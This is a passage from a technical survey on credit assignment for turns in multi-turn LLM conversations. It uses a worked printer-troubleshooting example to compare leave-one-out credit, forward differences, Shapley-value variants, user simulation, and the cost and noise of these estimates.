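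The probability of the right answer can also fall after a turn that later proves useful, as it did with the search about *Green Eggs and Ham*. TreeHCA can tolerate some of these false alarms because it then runs the alternative and compares outcomes. A harmful turn that causes no fall is a bigger problem because the method may never test it.

### Editing one turn and replaying the user

C3 and TreeHCA don't need to predict a user's reactions because they have no human user. Turn Surgery, the "Acknowledged" experiment by Li and colleagues, replayed the user's turns. Its baseline is the neutral filler, so an edit that helps shows that saying nothing would have been better than what the assistant said, but not that the assistant would usually have said something better.

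Most of the edits changed nothing, but at least one helped in 151 of the 237 conversations. In 100 of those 151, there were two or more turns whose replacement helped, so the damage often had no single source. The score was pass or fail for 157 of the 237 conversations, and in 48.4 per cent of these at least one edit turned failure into success.

A turn's position in the conversation hardly predicted how much editing it helped. Edits to earlier turns helped slightly more (the correlation between position and effect was −0.139), and the number of user messages between the edited turn and the final request had almost no relation to the effect (−0.005). A shortcut such as always blaming the assistant's most recent reply would therefore not have found the turns that mattered.

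These figures describe only conversations that had already gone wrong. On tasks with graded scores, that meant scoring at least 0.10 lower than when the same instructions were given all at once. A model that failed once may also succeed by chance on a second attempt, even without an edit, and repeated runs of the same edit did not always give the same result. Each conversation had about six edits, and if chance alone turned a failure into a success one time in ten, six independent attempts would produce at least one success in 47 per cent of conversations. The true rate of chance successes may be far lower, but measuring it would take repeated runs with the original turn left in place.

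In a larger experiment in the same paper, Li and colleagues replaced every assistant reply before the last one in 2,973 conversations, good and bad. Among the pass-or-fail conversations, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9 per cent). It also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7 per cent), which a test on failed conversations alone would have missed. The average score over all the conversations rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose by 0.223 for function-calling tasks but fell by 0.133 for coding, presumably because the final program often builds on earlier drafts.

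### Who answers as the user

Replay keeps the user's side fixed, but a real user who received a different reply might have written something else. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, state exactly what this assumes. A live user's next message has a probability that depends on the whole conversation so far:

P(next user message | all earlier messages from both sides).

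A frozen user behaves like someone who prepared a list of questions in advance:

P(next user message | the user's own earlier messages).

The second expression no longer contains the assistant's replies, so it misses every effect they have through the user. In the printer conversation, if "Acknowledged" replaced the clarifying question, the recorded user would still name the printer model, so the question's credit would fall from 2 points to 0. A wrong fix can also look less harmful than it was, because a user who would have given up after it keeps sending the recorded messages. Li and colleagues accept this limit and define their effects as conditional on the recorded user messages.

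Recordings can go out of date quickly. *The Replay Gap* (2026) studied agents that switch to a different language model part-way through a task. After an early switch, the agent's next action differed from the recorded one in about three-quarters of runs, compared with 35 per cent in one set-up and 6 per cent in the other for control runs without a switch. A researcher who judged an early switch by replaying the recorded steps would have scored 92 to 97 per cent of the later decisions against a situation that never arose. Switching models is a bigger change than rewriting one reply, and the recordings contained an agent's own steps rather than a person's messages. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a conversation will return to its old course after an edit.

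The alternative is a user simulator, a model that reads the changed conversation and answers as the user. In C3's terms, the user is then a random component that the experimenter resamples. The credits are unbiased for real users only if the simulator's replies follow the same distribution as real users' replies, including replies that depend on facts missing from the transcript, such as whether a different fix would have worked on this printer. Otherwise the credits can be wrong for real users even when they are exactly right for simulated ones, and running more continuations won't correct the error.

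*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators as users in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The simulators were too cooperative and too alike, and they lacked realistic frustration and ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. I expect such patience to make the differences in credit between replies too small. If the simulated user cheerfully tries again after a wrong fix, the conversation may score almost as well as it would have with the right one.

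Telling a simulator to be less patient may not be enough to make it realistic. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) cites Google's ConvApparel, a collection of 4,146 shopping conversations, where a simulator told to quit if overly annoyed still fell short of realistic behaviour. Models trained to play users sound more natural. The best simulator in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), UserLM-2.0, could produce 100 valid conversations for $0.11, compared with $205.20 for GPT-5.6-Sol, but real conversations still led it by 28.2 per cent on naturalness.

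These errors should matter least near the end of a conversation. Crediting the last turn requires no further user messages, while crediting the first may require a simulator to write nearly all of the user's side.

Gao and colleagues trained assistants with both kinds of user. Their method, REFUEL, picks a turn at random, samples two replies to the same conversation up to that point, and continues the conversation from each reply to the end. The difference between the two final reward-model scores is an unbiased estimate of how much better one reply is than the other, but it is noisy because each reply gets only one continuation.

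With a simulated user and conversations of up to five turns, GPT-4 preferred the REFUEL-trained model to the original in 56.6 per cent of comparisons on average. The best competing method, which trained only the last turn, won 54.2 per cent. REFUEL did worse than several competitors on the first turn and better on the third and fourth, as one would expect from training that values a reply by what follows it. REFUEL also came first when the user's questions were fixed in advance, winning 82.8 per cent of comparisons on one dataset against 80.2 for the nearest competitor. But each test used the same kind of user as the training, so neither measures how the assistants would do with real people.

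*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) tested whether simulating the rest of the conversation is worthwhile. One assistant trained on real conversation histories, with LLM judges scoring only its next reply. Others trained in whole conversations with different user simulators. Only the assistant whose simulator was sufficiently human-like consistently matched or beat the one trained without a simulator. With a poor simulator, continuing the conversation may therefore work no better than scoring the reply alone.

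## Averaging a turn's contribution over subsets of turns

How much a turn adds to the score depends on which other turns are already there. In the printer conversation, the fix adds 4 points on its own, 6 after the question, and nothing if its reworded copy is already present. Leave-one-out credit and the forward difference each use one of these amounts, while the Shapley value averages over all of them.

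Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide what a team earns among its members. Here the members are the assistant's turns. A coalition is any set S of turns that stay while the others are removed, and the value function v gives each coalition a score. The eight scores of the printer conversation define a value function for three turns.

To find a turn's Shapley value, start from a conversation with no assistant turns and add them one at a time in some order. Note how much the score changes when the turn in question arrives, repeat this for every possible order, and take the average:

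φ(t) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(the turns before t, plus t) − v(the turns before t)],

where n is the number of turns and n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 is the number of orders. Many orders lead to the same comparison, because it matters only which turns come before t and not how they are arranged. Grouping those orders together gives the second form of the formula:

φ(t) = the sum, over all coalitions S without t, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S plus t) − v(S)].

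Here |S| is the number of turns in S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the turns in S come before t. With three turns, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/3, each single turn 1/6, and the remaining pair 1/3. The fix therefore gets 1/3 × 4 + 1/6 × 6 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/3 × 0 = 2.33 points. The order form gives the same result:

| Order of adding the turns | Turn 1 (question) | Turn 2 (fix) | Turn 3 (fix, reworded) |
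|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 1.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

Every row adds up to 6, so the exact averages do too. The first row contains the forward differences. A turn's leave-one-out credit is its entry in the rows where that turn comes last.

| Turn | Leave-one-out credit | Forward difference | Shapley value |
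|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (question) | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 2 (fix) | 0 | 6 | 2.33 |
| 3 (fix, reworded) | 0 | 0 | 2.33 |
| Sum | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Only the Shapley value credits both the question and the fix, but it is also the only one that credits the repeat. Averaging tends to spread credit out in this way. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compared Shapley-style credits with leave-one-out credits for teams of agents. The Shapley-style credits were worse at ranking the decisive contributions at the top. According to the paper, this is because averaging over many coalitions dilutes the credit for a sharp contribution while steady, unremarkable behaviour still receives credit, and because estimates from a few orders are noisy.

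Some methods are named after Shapley values but don't average over subsets. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents the Shapley formula but gives each agent in a team its leave-one-out credit.

### Four axioms

Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms. For the turns of a conversation, they are:

- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to v(all turns) − v(no turns).
- **Symmetry:** two turns get equal credit if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them.
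- **Null player:** a turn that never changes the score, whatever else is present, gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if the score is the sum of two scores, such as one for accuracy and one for tone, a turn's credit is the sum of its credits for each.

Leave-one-out credit breaks only the first of these, and the forward difference breaks only the second.

The axioms determine the credits only once v is chosen. Any rule that scores every coalition has its own Shapley values, which satisfy all four axioms. Suppose the assistant may continue from the remaining turns after some are removed, and that it always gets the printer working in the end. Then v is 8 for all eight coalitions and every turn gets zero. Credits of 1.33, 2.33 and 2.33 and credits of 0, 0 and 0 would both satisfy the axioms for the same conversation. The first set measures what each turn adds to the transcript, and the second measures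 how much the assistant depended on having already written it. Whether to use a placeholder, whether to remove the user's reply along with the turn, and which scorer to use are also part of choosing v, so the proof of uniqueness does not determine them.

A set of turns may not have a single score. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, object that the same subset can have different effects in a different order. For example, asking a question before offering a fix may affect the conversation differently from offering the fix first. The simplest solution is to keep the remaining turns in their original order, which makes v well defined. The orders in the Shapley formula are then used only to calculate the average, and no reordered conversation is scored. *SSVPO*, a training method for mathematical reasoning,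 instead measures each step's contribution by reordering the steps.

### Should the repeat earn as much as the fix?

Symmetry requires turns 2 and 3 to get the same credit. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper that proposes training teams of agents on Shapley values, claims instead that an agent that duplicates another's work earns almost no credit. The printer conversation is a counterexample. If it had ended after the fix, the question would have got 1 point and the fix 5. With the repeat added, the fix and the repeat get 2.33 points each and the question gets 1.33. More repeats would lower the credit for each copy, but they would lower the original's credit equally. If the fix appeared three times, the question and each appearance of the fix would get 1.5 points.

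The equal split makes sense for some purposes, such as shortening the transcript, where an editor could keep either copy. For training, turn 3 should be judged by whether it was a good idea to write it after turn 2. It wasn't, yet the repeat gets more credit than the question. An assistant trained directly on these credits would learn to repeat itself more readily than to ask.

The credits also depend on whether the repeat in turn 3 is useful without turn 2. If turn 3 had only told the user to try the earlier suggestion again, it would add nothing with or without turn 2. That would make it a null player, and the credits would be 1, 5 and 0.

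Jiang and colleagues use this kind of dependence to assign credit. Their method has an LLM trace which earlier content each part of the final answer draws on, and it ignores any chain of contributions if a shorter chain within it is enough to support the answer. In one of their examples, an agent rewrites another agent's key evidence, but the final answer needs only the original, so the rewriter gets no credit. In a test with three agents answering medical questions, the method's ranking of agents had a rank correlation of 0.814 with the ranking from rerunning every subset, and it took 85.7 per cent fewer model calls. This agreement is encouraging, but the method relies on the LLM's reading of a single run. Outside such simple workflows, its results can disagree with what happens when an agent actually fails.

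### Adding the turns only in the order they came

The repeat gets credit because half of the orders put it before the fix, which never happened. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, allow some orders to count more than others. They developed the idea to explain a model's predictions in terms of its inputs, but it applies equally to turns:

φ_w(t) = the sum, over all orders, of w(order) × [v(the turns before t, plus t) − v(the turns before t)],

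where the weights w are zero or more and add up to 1. Efficiency, null player and additivity hold for any such weights, because they already hold in each order separately. Symmetry generally fails unless all the orders count equally. The axioms then no longer single out one answer, since the remaining three permit every choice of weights.

Frye and colleagues' case against symmetry concerns redundant inputs. If one input completely determines another, one may want to give the first all the credit, and symmetry forbids this. They therefore propose counting only the orders in which known causes come before their effects. Earlier turns can influence later ones but not the reverse, so the strictest version for a conversation gives the spoken order a weight of 1 and every other order a weight of 0. The sum then has a single term:

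φ_w(t) = v(turns 1 to t) − v(turns 1 to t − 1) = F(t).

This is the forward difference, so the forward difference keeps three of the four axioms. It needs only n + 1 scores, while the full average needs 2ⁿ. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) proves that restricting the orders can make exact calculation practical in some cases where ordinary Shapley values are impractical to compute.

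Frye and colleagues tried the strict time order on one-second recordings of brain activity, which a neural network classified as showing a seizure or not. Ordinary Shapley values spread the credit over all 178 time steps. In time order, the credit fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps, because the later steps added little to what the network could predict from the earlier ones. The repeated fix gets no credit for the same reason.

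*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) shows how imposing an order on a model's inputs can misassign credit. In its example, a model has two inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Knowing either input alone leaves the expected output at 1/2, while knowing both determines the output. When the output is 1, ordinary Shapley values give each input 1/4. Declaring that the first input comes before the second changes the credits to 0 and 1/2, even if the first has no influence on the second. The clarifying question loses its credit in the same way.

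A partial restriction can avoid this. If we require only that the fix come before its repeat, three orders remain (1, 2, 3; 2, 1, 3; and 2, 3, 1), and their average gives the question 1.33 points, the fix 4.67 and the repeat 0. This is probably closest to how most people would divide the credit. But the assistant also used the answer to its question when it chose the fix, so we could equally require the question to come before the fix. Only the spoken order would then remain, and the question would drop back to zero. The credits therefore depend on which dependencies someone chooses to count.

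Even so, Heskes and colleagues accept that restricting the orders may be preferable when there is a clear order in time. They cite psychological work suggesting that people tend to credit the root cause in a chain of events. In the printer conversation the root cause would be the question, which gets no credit under the strict order. The difference comes from how v handles missing inputs. Their value function fills them in with what is likely given the known inputs, so an early cause gets credit for its later effects, whereas the table of printer scores leaves the missing turns out.

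Letting the conversation continue fills in the missing turns in a similar way. As before, the average final score after the question is 7.4. Suppose the average from the user's opening message is only 6.4, because the assistant doesn't always ask the question. After the right fix, the score is 8 with or without a repeat. Adding the turns in the order they were spoken then gives the question 1 point, the fix 0.6 and the repeat 0. These are the same differences that VinePPO calculates. The question's zero in the earlier calculation therefore came from the combination of the time order and the choice of v, and changing v alone removes it.

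*cc-Shapley* (2026) describes another inconsistency, which appears when the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes its symptoms. It shouldn't affect turn credit, because the turns come before the score.

### LLM-made credits for social conversations

The most direct test of Shapley values on dialogue turns uses SOTOPIA, a set of scenes in which two language models play characters with private goals. For example, one may be trying to sell furniture with a missing handle while the other wants a low price. GPT-4o then scores from 0 to 10 how fully each character achieved its goal, and also rates other aspects of the conversation, such as its effect on their relationship.

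The baseline in that test, *SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), has GPT-4o read a finished conversation and rate each utterance's contribution from 0 to 1. An utterance's credit is this rating multiplied by the conversation score. *SOTOPIA-RL* computes separate credits for the goal, the relationship and the knowledge gained, puts the three on a common scale, and averages them. A reward model then learns to predict an utterance's credit from the conversation up to that point, and GRPO trains the assistant with these predictions as rewards.

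On SOTOPIA's 14 hardest scenes, Yu and colleagues compared several ways of assigning the credits. The partner was the starting model, which had learned to imitate GPT-4o's conversations.

| Credits used in training | Goal score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.76 |
| Full score for every utterance | 5.61 |
| Full score for one utterance, zero for the rest | 6.64 |
| Shares that must add up to the score | 6.74 |
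| Separate ratings, goal only | 7.21 |
| Separate ratings, all three aspects | 7.81 |

An assistant trained with credits that had to add up to the total, as efficiency requires, did worse than one trained with credits that did not. This may be because shares of a fixed total get smaller as a conversation gets longer, even if every utterance is good. But when Yu and colleagues used the reward models only to pick the best of several candidate replies, the model trained on these shares did better, scoring 7.20 against 6.97. It is therefore unclear whether efficiency matters for training.

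The ratings depend heavily on hindsight. When the LLM saw only the conversation up to each utterance, the trained assistant scored 6.69 instead of 7.81. In 20 conversations, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with those of four human annotators at 0.64 to 0.77, while the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at 0.72 to 0.93. GPT-4o's judgments of which utterances mattered are therefore similar to people's, but neither GPT-4o nor the annotators tested their judgments by removing utterances.

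### SAVOIR

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOIR*, replace the LLM's ratings with Shapley values. They calculate v(S) in four steps:

1. Build a history that contains only the turns in S and the partner's replies to them.
2. Let two models continue the conversation from there to its end.
3. Score the result, with a weight of 0.5 for the goal, 0.3 for the relationship and 0.2 for knowledge.
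4. Do this twice and take the average.

KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of coalitions, then computes the credits. The credits are rescaled and used to train a reward model, which is then used to train the assistant, much as in Sotopia-RL.

Because the conversation continues, v(no turns) is the assistant's expected score if it started afresh. The credits therefore divide up the increase in expected score that the recorded turns provide. In the paper's worked example, Mia wants to finish a level of her video game while Benjamin wants help with a speech. The value is 5.0 with none of Mia's four turns and 8.0 with all of them. Her third turn, which offers Benjamin a detailed outline once she has played for five more minutes, raises the value by 2.5 when it is added first and by 1.2 when it is added last. It gets 1.5 points, and the other turns get 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3, for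 a total of 3. If Mia would have done just as well by starting again, the credits would add up to zero, and if she would have done better, they would add up to a negative number.

On the hard scenes with GPT-4o as the partner, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with SAVOIR scored 7.18 for its goal, while the same model trained with Sotopia-RL scored 6.68. Feng and colleagues say that they reproduced the Sotopia-RL results with its official code, under the same limits on computing hardware. But Yu and colleagues had reported 7.17 for the same base model and partner. Comparing the two papers in all four settings makes SAVOIR's advantage look much smaller:

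| Scenes and partner | SAVOIR | Sotopia-RL in Feng and colleagues | Sotopia-RL in Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, GPT-4o | 7.18 | 6.68 | 7.17 |
| All, GPT-4o | 8.42 | 8.31 | 8.31 |
| Hard, itself or starting model | 7.93 | 7.81 | 7.81 |
| All, itself or starting model | 8.43 | 7.80 | 8.57 |

For the last two rows, Feng and colleagues say that each model talked to itself, while Yu and colleagues used the starting model as the partner, so those comparisons are less exact. The 7.80 in the last row may also be a copying error, because Yu and colleagues give that score for the starting model before any reinforcement learning. Against the original Sotopia-RL results, SAVOIR leads by 0.01, 0.11 and 0.12 and trails by 0.14. Differences this small could easily be chance. For the hard scenes with GPT-4o as the partner, Yu and colleagues report 7.17 in one table and 7.39 in another.

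Feng and colleagues also tested the two parts of their method separately, in the setting where their lead was 0.50:

| Credits used in training | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Sotopia-RL's ratings | 6.68 |
| Simulation only | 6.89 |
| Shapley only | 6.96 |
| Simulation and Shapley (SAVOIR) | 7.18 |

The simulation-only version rewards each turn with v(that turn alone) instead of averaging over coalitions. It uses the same kind of value function as the full method, so the increase from its 6.89 to the full method's 7.18 is the best evidence that the averaging helps. But the paper gives no error bars for these results, and the increase is not much larger than the gap between Yu and colleagues' two figures.

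The Shapley-only version is harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues say it uses the full conversation's final outcome as v(S). Taken literally, this gives every subset of turns the same value, so no turn changes the score and all the credits are zero. If they set v(no turns) to zero instead, the first turn added would get the whole score in every order, and averaging over orders would give every turn an equal share. Under either reading, good and bad turns get the same credit, which makes an improvement from 6.68 to 6.96 hard to explain. The appendices don't give another definition. Perhaps this version scored the shortened transcripts without continuing them, but until that is clear, we can learn little about Shapley values from its result.

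Five expert annotators also compared the two methods on the 14 hard scenes. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the strategic quality of SAVOIR's replies at 4.06 on average, against 3.41 for Sotopia-RL's. They found SAVOIR's credits fairer in 67.1 per cent of comparisons and Sotopia-RL's fairer in 15.7 per cent. They also judged SAVOIR better at recognising turns that set up later success in 62.9 per cent of comparisons, and Sotopia-RL better in 15.7 per cent. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. These judgements are better evidence for SAVOIR than the goal scores, but they show only that the credits look right to people, who had no more access to the alternative conversations than GPT-4o did.

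### When the same coalition gets different scores

SAVOIR's values come from simulations, so calculating v(S) twice can give two different numbers. An LLM judge causes the same problem if its scores vary. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) works out which of the Shapley axioms still hold in this case. It studies parts of a prompt instead of turns, but the algebra is the same.

Efficiency fails if subsets are scored again for every comparison. In the printer conversation, the score with only the question present raises the question's credit and lowers the credits of the two later turns. If the scorer returns 2.3 for one comparison and 1.8 for another, these effects no longer cancel, and the credits don't add up to the rise in score.

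The symmetry and null player properties still hold in a limited sense. If two turns receive identical scores in every comparison, they get identical credits. Naudot and colleagues don't claim this is likely, and with a noisy scorer identical scores almost never occur. The fix and the repeat would usually get slightly different credits even though they are equally useful, and a turn that did nothing would usually get a little credit or blame.

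Scoring each coalition once and reusing the result restores efficiency, and all the axioms then hold exactly for that set of scores. Another set would produce different credits that also add up correctly, so a correct total does not show that the individual credits are accurate. Naudot and colleagues warn that reusing scores can make a system look more predictable than it is. Averaging several scores per coalition makes the credits steadier, but it restores efficiency only if the averages are also reused. SAVOIR averages two simulations for each coalition and uses that value throughout.

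Naudot and colleagues also test a compromise between leave-one-out credit and the full Shapley value. They calculate Shapley values within a short window of neighbouring items while keeping everything outside the window in place, then move the window along and average the results. Even with a perfect scorer, this method violates both efficiency and symmetry. With a window of two turns, the question in the printer conversation would get 2 points, the fix 1.5 and the repeat 3, for a total of 6.5. The fix gets half as much as the repeat because it belongs to two windows, and in one of them the repeat is always present.

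## What the estimates cost and how noisy they are

The printer conversation has three assistant turns, so there are eight coalitions to score, and each further turn doubles that number. Leave-one-out credit needs one score for the full conversation and one for each removal. Forward differences need one score before the first turn and one after each turn, so both methods take n + 1 scores for n turns. Attention redistribution takes a single score and divides it in proportion to the attention weights, which measure how strongly the reward model used each part of the text.

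| Method | Scores for n turns | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention redistribution | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 6 | 11 | 21 |
| Forward differences | n + 1 | 6 | 11 | 21 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | 32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

With a suitable reward model, forward differences can take almost as little compute as attention. RED, for example, gets all its scores from one forward pass over the answer. Leave-one-out can't get all its scores from a single pass, because removing a turn changes the model's input from that point on.

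### Scoring a text or simulating a new one

The table assumes that every text to be scored already exists. If the conversation has to continue after each change, writing the new turns takes far more computation than scoring them. Drawing four possible replies at each turn of a ten-turn conversation and running four continuations of each takes 760 new assistant turns and 720 simulated user messages, whereas leave-one-out on the fixed text takes 11 readings. Resampling the first turn accounts for 148 of the new assistant turns, and resampling the last accounts for only 4.

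Sharing the opening saves some of this work. When C3 draws two plans and four solutions for each, its team writes 10 messages, while eight separate runs would write 16. In Chen and colleagues' training runs with the longer message limit, C3 used 120 million tokens, MAPPO used 192 million and MAGRPO used 214 million. Branching can therefore use fewer tokens than training methods that already run each problem several times.

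One way to avoid simulation is to ask an LLM what would have happened. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on teams of four to six GPT-5.4 agents. They removed agents rather than turns, and reran the team with every subset of its members on 100 tasks from each of four benchmarks. The reruns cost from $41 for a set of office tasks to $1,417 for a set of research questions. An LLM judge that only predicted the results cost $3.70 and $5.49 on the same two sets.

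On PlanCraft, a set of planning tasks based on the game Minecraft, the judges' predictions were wrong in about 30 to 52 per cent of individual cases, mostly because they predicted success where the reduced team failed. GPT-5.4 was no better at this than the smaller GPT-5-mini.

### Approximating the Shapley value

The simplest approximation averages over a random sample of orders instead of all n! of them:

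1. Draw a random order of the turns.
2. Add the turns in that order and note how much the score changes when each one arrives.
3. Repeat this for m orders and average each turn's changes.

Each order of n turns needs n − 1 new scores, because all orders share the score with no turns and the score with all turns. With 20 turns, 100 orders take 1,902 scores, while the exact answer takes about a million. With 10 turns, 100 orders take up to 902 scores, only slightly fewer than the 1,024 needed for the exact answer.

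The typical error of the average is s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the turn's contribution from one order to another. In the printer conversation, the fix contributes 6 points in one order, 4 in two and 0 in three, so s is 2.43. With 100 random orders, the typical error in its credit would be 0.24 points, and halving that error would take 400 orders.

KernelSHAP, which SAVOIR uses, makes better use of each score. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It looks for credits that predict the score of any coalition by simple addition:

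v(S) ≈ v(no turns) + the sum of φ(t) over the turns t in S.

The method scores a sample of coalitions and chooses the credits φ(t) that make the squared errors of these predictions as small as possible, with each error multiplied by the weight

w(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that KernelSHAP handles these two as strict conditions. The prediction for no turns must equal v(no turns), and the credits must add up to the whole rise in score.

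With three turns, every coalition except the empty and full ones has a weight of 1/3. The best-fitting credits for the printer conversation are 1.33, 2.33 and 2.33, which are the Shapley values. They predict a score of 5.67 for the question and the fix together, but the actual score is 8, because a simple sum can't capture how these two turns depend on each other. With ten turns, a coalition of one or nine turns has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) points out that other weights would lead to other rules for dividing the credit.

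Regression over every coalition gives the exact Shapley values, and estimates from a sample of coalitions approach them as the sample grows. The method is efficient because each score helps to estimate every turn's credit, which *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) identifies as its main attraction. In the tests of *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), regression was much more accurate than averaging over random orders for two decision trees, one that used 10 inputs and one that used 3 out of 100. Neither regression nor averaging corrects a poorly chosen v.

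Owen values reduce the number of coalitions by grouping the turns into blocks, such as all the turns about one request. They average only over the orders that keep each block's turns together. In the printer conversation, if the fix and its repeat form one block, four of the six orders remain, and the credits are 1, 2.5 and 2.5.

For 20 turns in five blocks of four, exact Owen values need 1,152 scores. The saving depends on having several blocks of moderate size. Lu and colleagues put the team's coordinator in one block and all the other agents in another, so they still had to run every subset. The credits also depend on the grouping. Putting the question and the fix in one block and the repeat in another would give them credits of 1.5, 2.5 and 2.

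### SAVOIR's simulation bill

SAVOIR estimates Shapley values from at most 200 coalitions per conversation and simulates each coalition twice. That is up to 400 simulated conversations per recorded conversation, or up to 3 million for the 7,500 in its training set.

The actual number is probably about half as large. Feng and colleagues use 12n + 2 coalitions for n assistant turns, up to a limit of 200. These always include the empty and full coalitions, each turn alone, and the conversation with each turn missing. Feng and colleagues estimate about 196 simulations for a typical conversation, or 1.47 million in total. They say this figure is for conversations with 16 assistant turns, but the formula gives 388 simulations for 16 turns and 196 for 8. Eight is also more plausible, because the recorded conversations have 10 to 20 turns shared between two speakers. For conversations with six or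 fewer assistant turns, the formula gives more coalitions than exist, so the exact calculation would take fewer simulations.

One appendix describes the training set as 7,500 annotated utterances rather than 7,500 conversations. If that is right, the total would be about an eighth of the 1.47 million. Feng and colleagues report that it took 20 hours on two A100 GPUs to calculate the credits and train the reward model, compared with 56 hours for the reinforcement learning that follows.

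Training a reward model on the credits means the simulations only have to be run once, because the trained model can then credit each new reply in one pass. The reinforcement learning stage makes 2,000 updates with eight conversations each, and calculating fresh Shapley values for those 16,000 conversations would take about 3.1 million more simulations. The reward model also smooths out some noise, because random errors in the credits of similar replies tend to cancel, but it still learns any consistent error.

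Annotating fewer conversations to save money made the trained assistant worse. Its goal score on the hard scenes fell from 7.18 to 6.23 when the credits came from 2,000 conversations instead of 7,500. That is below the 6.68 that Feng and colleagues measured for Sotopia-RL, which needs no such simulations.

### How much one credit varies

An LLM judge can give the same text different scores, and the credits vary with them. Suppose each score of the printer conversation has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. A leave-one-out credit or a forward difference subtracts one score from another, so its error has a standard deviation of 1.41. A Shapley value combines eight different scores whose errors partly cancel, so its error has a standard deviation of only 0.75. Some of the extra calls that Shapley values need therefore make the credits more precise. Leave-one-out could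 also use eight calls by scoring each of its four texts twice, which would reduce the standard deviation of its error to 1.

Continuations add the luck of everything that happens later. Chen and colleagues derive a formula for how much this affects C3's credits:

variance of a credit = σ²n² / [B(n − 1)].

In this formula, n is the number of alternative replies, not the number of turns, and B is the total number of continuations sampled for one turn. The variance of the final score when the reply stays the same is σ², which includes any variation in the judge's scoring. With n = 4 and B = 16, each reply gets four continuations, and the estimate's variance is 16σ²/(16 × 3) = σ²/3. The reply's own average contributes σ²/4 of this, and the baseline, which averages the other 12 continuations, contributes σ²/12.

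For a score that is equally likely to be 1 or 0, σ² is 0.25 and the credit has a standard deviation of 0.29, so a reply that raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points could easily get a negative credit. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.05 would take about 530 continuations for one turn.

The variance is smallest with two alternatives, but this doesn't make two the best choice. Two alternatives allow only one comparison, and the formula ignores the variation in which alternatives the assistant happens to write.

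The formula has no term for the length of the conversation, but length still matters because a fixed budget has to cover more turns, and because σ² and the differences between replies may change. Chen and colleagues measured these effects in six workflows, with four alternatives and four continuations of each. They split each set of four continuations into two pairs and ranked the alternatives using each half. The split-half reliability is the correlation between the two rankings. In the table, signal is the variance of the alternatives' true values, and noise is the variance of an average over four continuations.

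| Workflow | Decision points | Reliability | Signal | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent chain | 2 | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| Three-agent chain | 3 | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 4 | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 4 | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Five-agent chain | 5 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Ten-agent chain | 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

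Reliability falls mainly because the signal shrinks. Between the shortest and longest chains, the noise roughly doubles while the signal falls by a factor of about 25. If each half averages two continuations, the expected reliability is signal/(signal + 2 × noise). This is within 0.04 of the measured value in all six workflows. By the same formula, a reliability of 0.5 would require roughly 65 continuations of each alternative in each half for the ten-agent chain, compared with one or two for the two-agent chain.

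These figures cover only the first message in each workflow. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only restates the problem, so the alternatives to its message hardly differ in value. The credit for a later, more consequential message might be much more reliable. Length alone doesn't determine reliability either, since credit was more reliable with two agents taking two turns each than in the three-agent chain, which has fewer decision points.

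### Repeating the same edit

Li and colleagues' results for Turn Surgery varied between runs even though they set the model's temperature to 0, which should remove randomness by making the model always pick the most likely next token. They took 60 conversations, chose the edit with the largest effect in each, and ran it twice more. In 43 cases (71.7 per cent), all three runs agreed on whether the edit raised the score, lowered it or left it unchanged. Pairs of runs agreed 81.1 per cent of the time. The largest effects are more likely to be partly due to chance, so these rates may not apply to ordinary edits.

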